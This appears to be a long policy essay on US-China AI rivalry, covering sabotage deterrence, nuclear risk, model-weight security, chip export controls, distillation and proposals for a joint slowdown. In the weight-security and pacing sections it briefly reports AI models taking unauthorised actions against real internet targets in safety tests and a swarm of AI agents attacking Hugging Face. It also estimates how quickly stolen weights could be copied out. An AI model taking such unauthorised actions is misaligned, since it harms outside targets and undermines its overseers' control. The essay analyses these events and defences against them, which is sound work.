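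Progress might also come too fast for spies to report it, and they would have to watch a dozen or more laboratories. The spying itself could cause trouble, because an agent who learns how far a rival has got may also learn how to catch up. Under MAIM, a state that feared sabotage would want to look less advanced than it was, whereas Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force to deter the United States.

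Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, with or without MAIM. They are partly right, because a frightened government might attack on poor information even if nobody had proposed a doctrine of sabotage. But a declared threat to attack gives every developer another reason to hide its work, which leaves other governments with worse information. MAIM is supposed to make states more open, but they would have to reveal their progress to the governments threatening to destroy it.

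Critics also complain that MAIM has no clear red line, a limit a state must not cross if it wants to avoid attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is one. They add that a threat can work without an exact limit. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the power grid.

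Outsiders may have trouble telling how much of a laboratory's research its AI systems are doing, though, whereas everyone notices a blackout. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that an early form of the process may already be under way, since AI coding agents now play a crucial part in AI engineering. A developer could move from heavy use of AI to full automation without any change visible to satellites.

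Deterrence also depends on rivals having time to respond. David Abecassis of MIRI thinks a recursion might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, before a rival could act. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months or years. If a recursion proves too fast, they suggest earlier red lines with wider margins, which states would need inspections to enforce. An earlier line would leave more time but also forbid more ordinary commercial work, so developers would be less willing to accept it.

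### Delay and dispersal

A government might carry on with its project despite the threat of sabotage. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND pointed out in 2025 that a state that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose a project costs 20, would be worth 100 if it succeeded, and has a 30 per cent chance of escaping sabotage. Its expected value is 30, which is 10 more than it costs, so the government does better to try. Sabotage takes away only the project, whereas nuclear retaliation deters because it would destroy far more than the attacker hoped to win.

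Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state that refused to stop, because it would force that state to spend money on protection. They add that if other states threatened to sabotage only the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, the developer would have reason to choose safer ones. This is the best part of their reply, because the threat then only has to make one way of building AI less attractive than another. Their argument that a rival would confirm its belligerent intentions by hardening its data centres is less convincing, because a company with no interest in world domination would also want to keep hackers out.

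An attack may also gain very little time. If a missile strike only delayed a project and spared the attacker a quarter of its loss, the benefit in the example would be 0.7 × 250, or 175, even if the project was certain to succeed. That is less than the strike's cost of 200. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to delay superintelligence for some years, until states can move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement. The value of a delay would then depend on whether the two governments used it to negotiate, and an attack would make negotiation harder.

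States could also hide or scatter their projects. The RAND critics estimated that an attacker would have to hit hundreds of targets in the other country, which neither the United States nor China could do without nuclear weapons. MAIM therefore works best if both sides agree to leave their data centres exposed. The superpowers set a precedent in the ABM Treaty by leaving most of their cities undefended, but each could retaliate after any attack. Exposing a data centre gives its owner no such protection and makes an attack on it more tempting.

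Two proposals from RAND researchers would do the opposite. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI projects, and to disperse, hide and defend them in case the promise fails. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours a more resilient AI industry, along with ways to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons. It aims to avoid disaster during the race, rather than to win or slow it. In the sabotage example, a project that could survive missiles as well as hackers would not be worth attacking. But a country would probably improve its computer security first, and until it had also dispersed its data centres, its rival would have more reason to bomb them. Resilience also would not help prevent a developer from losing control of its AI.

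### The risk of war

The RAND critics predicted in their 2025 commentary, which Mazarr quotes, that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and that MAIM could become "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold writes that this might happen because a state that thinks it is close to superintelligence expects an attack and so attacks first, and its rival can anticipate this.

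Hendrycks and Khoja regard the bid for total dominance as aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They expect more people to take this view as they come to understand superintelligence. A government whose data centres had just been bombed would be unlikely to agree, especially if it had been building a commercial product. Their best argument is that without cooperation, rational states would end up in conflict anyway, and an agreed escalation ladder at least offers them steps short of war.

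Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, supports half of that argument. His results suggest that states might well turn to sabotage, but not that sabotage would make their rivalry more stable. He models the United States and China in a series of games, the simplest of which is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but each country has an incentive to sabotage the other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the chance of a preemptive strike makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control. As in the other race models, the results depend on the chosen payoffs.

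Governments may be more cautious than these models assume. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They also worry about Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A crisis there would be dangerous even without AI, and an AI race would give the United States and China more to fight over.

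Covert sabotage is more likely than a missile strike because it costs less and the attacker can deny it. It could still lead to war, because a government that found hostile code in its data centres might not know whether the intruders had only tried to delay one model or had also got into its military networks.

### Could an AI lead defeat a nuclear deterrent?

L, the loss a state would suffer, depends largely on whether its nuclear weapons would still protect it. If they would, a rival's superintelligence might do the state 200 units of harm instead of 1,000. A missile strike would then prevent a loss of at most 140 but cause a loss of 200, so it would not be worthwhile even against a project that was certain to succeed.

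Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, describes three ways AI might weaken a nuclear deterrent. AI could help an attacker find and destroy all of a country's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles that survived.

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could make a strike to destroy a rival's nuclear forces realistic. In the version republished by the Foundation for American Innovation, he estimates that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth. The leading country could then afford satellites that track submarines and mobile launchers, missile defences in space, and more accurate warheads. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*,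 Pimpale stresses that engineers already know how to build these systems but cannot yet do so cheaply or quickly enough. His argument therefore doesn't require AI to discover new physics, but it does require factories, rockets and test programmes to become cheaper along with the designs.

As in the Cold War, a missile defence would be most useful against the few weapons left after a first strike. If the strike destroyed 95 per cent of a country's 400 warheads and the defence stopped 90 per cent of the rest, 2 would get through and could still destroy two cities.

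In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that any AI could make an attack on a rival's nuclear forces safe enough to try. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at almost the same moment, using thousands of pieces of equipment that nobody had tested together. Even with a 99 per cent chance of sinking each of ten submarines, there would be about a 10 per cent chance that at least one survived. The defender could add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or move its forces at random, which no amount of intelligence can predict. If the attacker's missile defences became very good, the defender could smuggle bombs into its cities instead. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash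 or blackmail a country's leaders, but thinks nuclear weapons would then be a minor worry.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a formula that shows why testing matters so much. A nuclear first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, D is the damage if the attempt fails, and I is the cost of making it. With D at 1,000 and I at 10, the prize must be worth 9,100 if the chance of success is 10 per cent, 122 if it is 90 per cent, and only 20 if it is 99 per cent. An attacker would have to know whether its chance was nearer 90 or 99 per cent, and Fearon's point is that neither it nor its AI could find out without trying.

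The same paper assumes that this restraint disappears in a race to AGI, because the winner would be too dominant for anyone to retaliate. Fearon rejects that assumption, pointing to North Korea, whose economy is tiny beside America's but whose nuclear weapons still make an invasion too dangerous. If he is right, the winner of an AI race could become far richer than its rivals and still be unable to conquer them.

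Fearon has the better argument about whether a government could trust such an attack to work, but its rival may still fear that it would try. Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection as Fearon, both warn that a state might strike first because it believed, rightly or wrongly, that it was about to lose its deterrent. Such a state might also give commanders more freedom to fire, or prepare to launch its missiles on the first warning. Fearon accepts that states would build more weapons to restore their ability to retaliate and that this would bring dangers of its own.

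Even on Pimpale's account, the leading country would have to launch a huge number of satellites and weapons into space before it could disarm anyone. Its rivals would see the launches and could respond with decoys, more submarines or demands for talks, instead of bombing a data centre years earlier because of what its computers might one day design. Pimpale fears that countries with weaker AI could not build countermeasures in time, but decoys and random movements need much less industry than a shield in space. A state that already has a secure nuclear force can protect itself against a rival's superintelligence more safely by strengthening that force than by threatening to attack the project.

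## Model weights and chips: what can be denied to a rival

A country that is ahead in AI can also try to stay ahead by denying its rival the means to catch up. It might withhold its ideas about how to train models, the chips to train them on, or the weights of the finished model.

Ideas about how to train models are the closest equivalent of a bomb design. Researchers take them from one employer to the next, publish some of them, and often come up with the same ones independently. Chips are the equivalent of fissile material, though they resemble an enrichment plant in that training a model does not use them up. Chips also go out of date. Uranium-235 made in 1945 would still work in a bomb, but the best chips of 2023 are already two generations behind, so a country that relies on smuggled chips has to keep smuggling them.

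Weights have no real nuclear counterpart, because a thief can copy them without the owner noticing that anything is missing.

### How long copying takes

A model with one trillion weights, at one byte each, is a file of one terabyte. A byte is eight bits, so over a connection of 100 megabits a second, which many homes have, the transfer takes

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 100,000,000 bits a second = 80,000 seconds

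or about 22 hours. This is not a minimum, because a thief could compress the file more than 16 times, according to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026).

A defender can use the same calculation. If the machines holding the weights could send out only one megabit a second, copying the uncompressed file would take 93 days. A thousand-word answer is about six kilobytes, so the machines could still send about 20 such answers a second. That might be enough for a laboratory's own staff, but not for a public service with hundreds of millions of users. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists limits of this kind, but the experts RAND consulted disagreed about them. Some thought they would be extremely useful, while others thought they would not work and would badly hamper normal use.

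Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the plans of the Nagasaki bomb in 1945, but the Soviets still needed four years to build the reactors and factories. Someone who steals a model's weights can use them much sooner. According to RAND, the thief would still need only chips to run the model and its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief might be able to work it out from the weights themselves.

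One server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, just enough to hold the model in this example. A criminal might need only one such server. A state that wanted to run thousands of copies for research would need thousands of servers, so a shortage of chips limits what it can gain from a theft.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could strip out a model's safeguards and pass on the unrestricted version, and that theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". Years is too high an estimate for the current race, in which the best Chinese models are only months behind. A stolen model also goes out of date, and the thief cannot learn from its weights how to train the next one.

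### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It identified 38 ways to steal model weights, such as guessing passwords, bribing staff and breaking in with weapons, and sorted attackers into five classes by their skill and resources. It also described the security a company would need against each class.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
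|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic access controls and updated software |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Good practice throughout the organisation, outside testing |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Tight limits on access, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | Protections built into hardware, four layers |
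| 5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Storage cut off from outside networks, eight layers |

The extra layers are there in case some fail. An attacker with a 30 per cent chance of getting through each layer would get through two layers 9 per cent of the time, four layers 0.8 per cent and eight layers less than 0.01 per cent. These figures assume that the layers fail independently, but an employee with the right permissions may get past several at once.

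RAND judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard methods could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It called security level 5 "currently not possible" and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. The experts it consulted agreed on the lower levels but not on the upper ones. Some thought level 3 would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights, with some wanting a few dozen at most.

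Level 5 is especially awkward for an AI company because it earns its money by connecting its models to the internet. The army could keep Los Alamos behind a fence because it did not have to sell what the laboratory made.

### What companies claim and what reviewers find

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced new security measures with its model Claude Opus 4, to protect the weights against attackers other than states. That month it also narrowed the standard these measures had to meet. According to its record of policy changes, the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders or any insider a state had compromised. Klaus Fuchs, the Manhattan Project physicist who passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, was an insider of both kinds.

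A year later, Anthropic said it aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" but could not promise a particular level of protection against future attackers. It also doubted that isolated networks, a central part of RAND's level 5, would be feasible within one or two years, although it thought powerful AI might arrive in that time. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the company's 2026 policy. That policy refers to RAND's level 4 and recommends that the industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive.

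One critic argues in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that staff at Google and Amazon, which host Anthropic's models, could access the weights if their executives agreed. He also suspects that Anthropic's deal to use Microsoft's data centres exposed the weights to less capable attackers. This is an outsider's guess, but outsiders cannot do much better because Anthropic leaves details of its defences out of its public plans to avoid helping attackers.

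Information on other companies is patchier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that some developers had promised to protect weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public commitment. In an undated essay for the Institute for Progress, researchers who worked on the RAND study wrote that Google DeepMind planned only level 2 security for some models that could help cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had promised no specific measures for comparable ones. Both companies may have changed their plans since. The researchers also wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier models and defend them against the most capable states. They wanted the American government to help build one, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. A first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which gives engineers requirements to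 work from, appeared in May 2026.

Companies now have to guard against their own models as well. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran one test 122 times on several models, and in ten runs a model took unauthorised action against real targets on the internet. According to the security blog ai.rud.is (2026), such incidents were the largest source of changes to Anthropic's next risk report, including its appendix on weight security. Anthropic already treats AI systems as possible insider threats in its plans for monitoring its development work.

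### Known thefts

The *International AI Safety Report* found no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025. Weights have leaked, however. RAND counts one clear case, and arguably a second, in which the weights of one of the best models of its time leaked and could not be recovered. The models belonged to Meta and the French company Mistral, and both companies had already given copies to outsiders.

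The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. National security experts told RAND that the public never hears about most major attacks by states. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions other breaches at leading AI companies, including a breach of Microsoft's email systems. In September 2026 Google reported that hackers were increasingly targeting AI models and source code, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

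The best-documented case concerns know-how about chips and data centres. American prosecutors accused Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, of copying more than 1,000 confidential files between May 2022 and May 2023 while secretly working for two Chinese companies. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* reports that the files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. Google did not detect unauthorised uploads until December 2023. Ding pleaded not guilty.

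Know-how of this kind is harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can give away a valuable idea. Its main remedy is compartmentalisation, in which employees learn only what their own work requires. To keep ideas from the most capable states, a laboratory might have to work in isolated buildings, vet its staff intensively and restrict their travel and remote work. Groves ran the Manhattan Project in much the same way, but this did not stop Fuchs from giving away its plans.

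### Learning from a rival's answers

Even perfect security for the weights would not stop distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. The copier sends the other model many questions and trains its own model to predict the answers, so that its model learns to behave more like the original. The original developer may have let its model try a programming problem hundreds of times before it learned a method that works, but the copier sees that method straight away in the answers.

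In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of copying the capabilities of American models on an industrial scale. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Anthropic has separately alleged that three Chinese laboratories held more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. China's foreign ministry called such accusations unfounded.

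The agencies described distillation as the "critical core" of these companies' development. But developers train large models on trillions of words, so billions of tokens are a very small share of the training data. Distillation probably helps most in the last stages of training, when a model learns to reason and follow instructions, and the company copying the model still needs chips for the rest. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* acknowledges that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and how much from its engineers' own ingenuity.

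American companies have begun to share information about suspected copying, according to Semafor's *US accuses China of AI theft*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions. A developer could stop distillation completely only by keeping its model to itself, which would leave it without customers.

### How long a lead lasts

Chinese developers also make advances of their own. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and credits DeepSeek with getting more out of fewer chips. It also reports that the best Chinese models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. In May 2026 the research institute Epoch AI put open-weight models only about four months behind the frontier. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so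 the two figures are hard to reconcile. They probably rest on different tests and dates. By either figure, the lead is much shorter than the one or two years Aschenbrenner thought a country would need to slow down safely.

The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If models start improving twice as fast, a developer that stays six months behind will be twice as far behind in ability.

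These lags limit what securing the weights can achieve. Suppose a rival could match a new model in six months without stealing anything. If spies would otherwise copy the weights one month after training, perfect security extends the owner's lead by five months. Each new model brings the same gain, so security could preserve a short lead but could not turn it into a long one. Security keeps a model's capabilities from criminals only until somebody releases an equally capable open-weight model.

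### Controls on chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. By late 2026 it required licences for exports to about 40 countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). But Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries' data centres. The Commerce Department had previously advised that its export rules did not cover computing power provided as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

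Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The rule measures this amount by multiplying each chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles, and it counts linked data centres together. The limit is 12 million and Nvidia's H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. This is far too few chips to train a frontier model.

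The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass chips on, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It formally abolished a set of January 2025 controls that the government had never enforced. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that these included an export control on the weights of some advanced models. The American government has therefore tightened its control of chips, which it can count, while dropping a control on easily copied model weights.

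Smuggling also limits what counting chips can achieve. In October 2025 a Houston businessman and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling, or trying to smuggle, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In another case, prosecutors say smugglers moved serial-number labels from real servers onto dummies (dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips*). American authorities also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese firms, of diverting chips to China (Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026)).

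Model weights may contain evidence of chip smuggling or remote access to chips abroad. Researchers found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States has never allowed Blackwell exports to China, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The patterns cannot show whether the chips were in China or in a rented data centre abroad.

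Leaks in chip controls do less damage than leaks in nuclear safeguards. Inspectors worry about eight kilograms of missing plutonium because it could be enough for a bomb, but a few thousand missing chips are a small part of what a developer needs for a frontier model. Chip controls can therefore slow a country down even if many chips get through.

### Do the controls slow China or make it self-sufficient?

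Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has given some of the best evidence that the controls work. In comments to investors that leaked in July 2026, he said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model, but Huawei could offer only 16,000. All of China's AI companies have to share Huawei's expected output of 750,000 chips for the year. Liang expected the shortage to last at least three years. He may have had reason to blame suppliers in front of investors, but little reason to help the case for American controls. When the new rule came out, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China".

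The controls have not produced a lead in proportion to the gap in chips. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power but leads by only half a year. Distillation, smuggled and rented chips, and clever engineering probably all help explain this. Money is another constraint on China, whose six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. The chip shortage may matter more for running models than for training them. Transformer reports that OpenAI planned to run its automated research assistant on about eight times as much effective computing power as DeepSeek has in total.

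Opponents of the controls argue that the restrictions push China to make its own chips. Chinese companies did work harder on this after 2022, and Huawei's chips improved. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its older H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with a 25 per cent charge on each chip. Officials seem to have concluded that limited sales could slow China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips without giving up the American lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

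Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these older chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, then stopped shipping them without explanation (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). By then the policy had critics inside the government as well as in Congress. Three unnamed people told The Information that a senior official had pressed his staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

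The American refusal to share nuclear technology with Britain after 1946 gave Britain a strong reason to build its own bomb, which supports part of the opponents' argument. But China wants its own chip industry whether or not Nvidia sells to it. When the H200 sales began, Chinese regulators were considering requiring buyers to purchase Chinese chips too. Under such a rule, American sales would have added to China's computing power without much weakening demand for Huawei's chips.

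Transformer accepts that controls speed up China's chip industry but argues that timing matters more. If AI becomes decisive within three or four years, a shortage now is worth a stronger competitor later. If it takes ten or fifteen years, the United States may have used its leverage too early, because it cannot threaten to cut off a country that makes its own chips. The controls probably do slow Chinese developers now, since the developers' own executives say so. Nobody can forecast AI confidently enough to know whether the controls will still look wise in the 2030s. Groves's attempt to corner uranium is a warning that a government willing to pay for enough slower chips can make do with them, as it could with poor ore.

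### Releasing weights openly

A developer can also give its weights away. Users can then run the model on their own machines, adapt it, and keep their data private. The security researcher ekr (2026) argues that people need open-weight models from developers they trust, because a model from an untrusted source may behave maliciously. If trustworthy developers keep their weights closed, anyone who needs a local model has to get one from somebody else.

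Open weights also help independent researchers, who can inspect and change the model itself, while a paying customer sees only its answers. Researchers could look for traces of banned chips in Chinese models only because the developers had published the weights. Openness also benefits people and countries that cannot afford to train a model. It limits the power of the few companies that can, which partly answers Katzke and Futerman's worry about whoever controls the most advanced AI.

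But a release is permanent, because a company cannot recall a file from thousands of computers. When a company runs a model itself, it can correct the model or cut off a customer who misuses it. Open-weight models attract hackers for the same reasons they attract everyone else. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

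China is now considering withholding AI from others too, and its developers have become more cautious. Alibaba kept back the weights of its latest Qwen model, and Tencent and Moonshot reduced their new models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks, and restricting the use of "world-leading" models abroad. If Chinese companies stop releasing their best weights, open-weight models may fall further behind the frontier.

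A developer could also delay a release. Z.AI, another Chinese company, warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it released the weights of its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, for defensive work. A four-month gap between a closed model and its open-weight equivalent can give defenders time to find and fix weaknesses, if they get access to the closed model. Delay makes more sense than permanent secrecy or immediate release for abilities that defenders can use to protect themselves. It makes less sense for help with biological weapons, because people cannot fix the body's weaknesses the way they fix software.

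### The price of secrecy

Some of the measures that protect a model also make it harder to study. The American agencies advise developers to secretly shorten the reasoning shown to suspected copiers or alter the answers they receive. A safety researcher who sends thousands of automated questions may look like a copier, and could publish results based on answers the developer had deliberately altered. Compartmentalisation can also hinder research inside a laboratory, because a safety team that cannot see how colleagues trained a model may miss the cause of a dangerous behaviour. Beria's officials compartmentalised information in this way when they kept useful measurements from their own physicists for a year.

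Secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to judge each other. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville asks whether a Chinese laboratory would tell the public about an accident like the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several such incidents in 2026, although no comprehensive federal law required it. China requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and many of its laboratories withhold details of their safety tests. Z.AI published a list of software weaknesses its model had found, then removed it and said future findings would go to state databases.

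Chinese silence about accidents could mean that there have been none, or that nobody has admitted them. If the American government cannot tell which, it has reason to assume the worst, as the Manhattan Project's scientists did about Germany. Developers can avoid some of this distrust by disclosing how a test went wrong and what would have prevented it. They need to keep the weights secret, and perhaps their newest training methods, but these disclosures would do little to help a rival catch up.

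## Proposals for the United States and China to slow down together

Export controls and sabotage slow a rival down against its will. An agreed slowdown would bind both countries, so each would need a reason to accept it and a way to check that the other was complying.

### From an atomic agency to pacing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. No leading laboratory agreed. That May Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the largest AI projects. The new agency would inspect systems, require audits and restrict how developers released them. In June António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, said he would favour such an agency.

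An inspectorate needs an agreed limit to check, however. Altman and his colleagues suggested capping how much the best models could improve each year, but did not explain how to measure improvement. In November 2025 MIRI researchers published a draft treaty that would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 needed.

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026) adopted the term that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said he had changed his mind about speed because AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, with milder incidents at other companies, including his own.

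Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the same sort of access as its employees. The evaluators would report incidents and examine both the finished models and how the company trained them. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not other companies did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

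He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also wanted the United States to keep its lead.

These two aims conflict unless China slows down too. If the United States is six months ahead and halves its speed while China keeps its pace, China catches up after a year. The United States will have made six months' progress in that year, so it gains six months for safety work. It would gain the same six months by stopping completely, because China would then catch up in six months. A country that slows down alone cannot gain more time than the length of its lead before its rival catches up. Amodei wants a year or two, so he needs China to take part, or export controls that slow it down about as much. Chinese developers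 might slow down anyway if the American models they learn from improved more slowly, but nobody knows by how much.

### How companies and governments answered

The heads of OpenAI and xAI also called for a slower pace. Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

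President Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 29 September he and six technology companies instead signed a voluntary White House accord. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee at each company. None of these measures limits how fast a company can improve its models, and nobody can enforce the accord in court.

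From Beijing, Amodei's plan looks like something democracies would agree on among themselves before bringing it to China. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, insisted that China take full part in discussions about AI and that more countries be heard. Its post, which appears in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, was otherwise optimistic about cooperation.

### What the November talks produced

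By then the two governments were already talking. In September Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in New York, according to China's commerce ministry. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington later that month, both governments announced that the dialogue would continue in November or sooner. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House called AI "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers.

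The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. If an AI agent from one country broke into the other's power grid, officials could explain that nobody had ordered an attack. But an investor points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that the two governments would first have to agree on what counts as an incident and who answers the call. Yuyuan Tantian suggested that the November talks could settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what would happen if a side failed to report one.

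Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry said that AI should remain under human control but mentioned no specific military limits (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). In November 2024 Xi had agreed with President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more kinds of military action, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

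Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details, and KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found that his trip had mostly produced agreements to keep talking. At the same summit he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation". He may have meant that he would accept a bargain between two governments but would not accept rules written by many governments.

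The leaders' meeting therefore produced a spoken promise about how armies use AI and a plan for further guardrails, but it did not slow AI development in either country. Bessent said competition would continue, and the new American rule on chips in foreign data centres took effect on the day the presidents met. Officials had not yet held their own session, which the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported was due on 27 November. Gilad Abiri suggested in the Chinese magazine *Caixin* that later talks could cover what developers must do before they release a system.

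### The problem of second place

Chinese leaders would have to consider how a slowdown would affect their country's position relative to the United States. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. The Soviet Union similarly objected to the Baruch Plan in 1946 because the United States would still have known how to build atomic bombs after giving up its own.

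Whether a limit has this effect depends on what it restricts. The table below uses invented figures, in which the United States starts 6 points ahead and each country gains one point a month without an agreement.

| Agreement | United States after a year | China after a year | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Both stop | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Both go at half speed | 12 | 6 | 6 |
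| Neither may pass the present American level | 6 | 6 | 0 |

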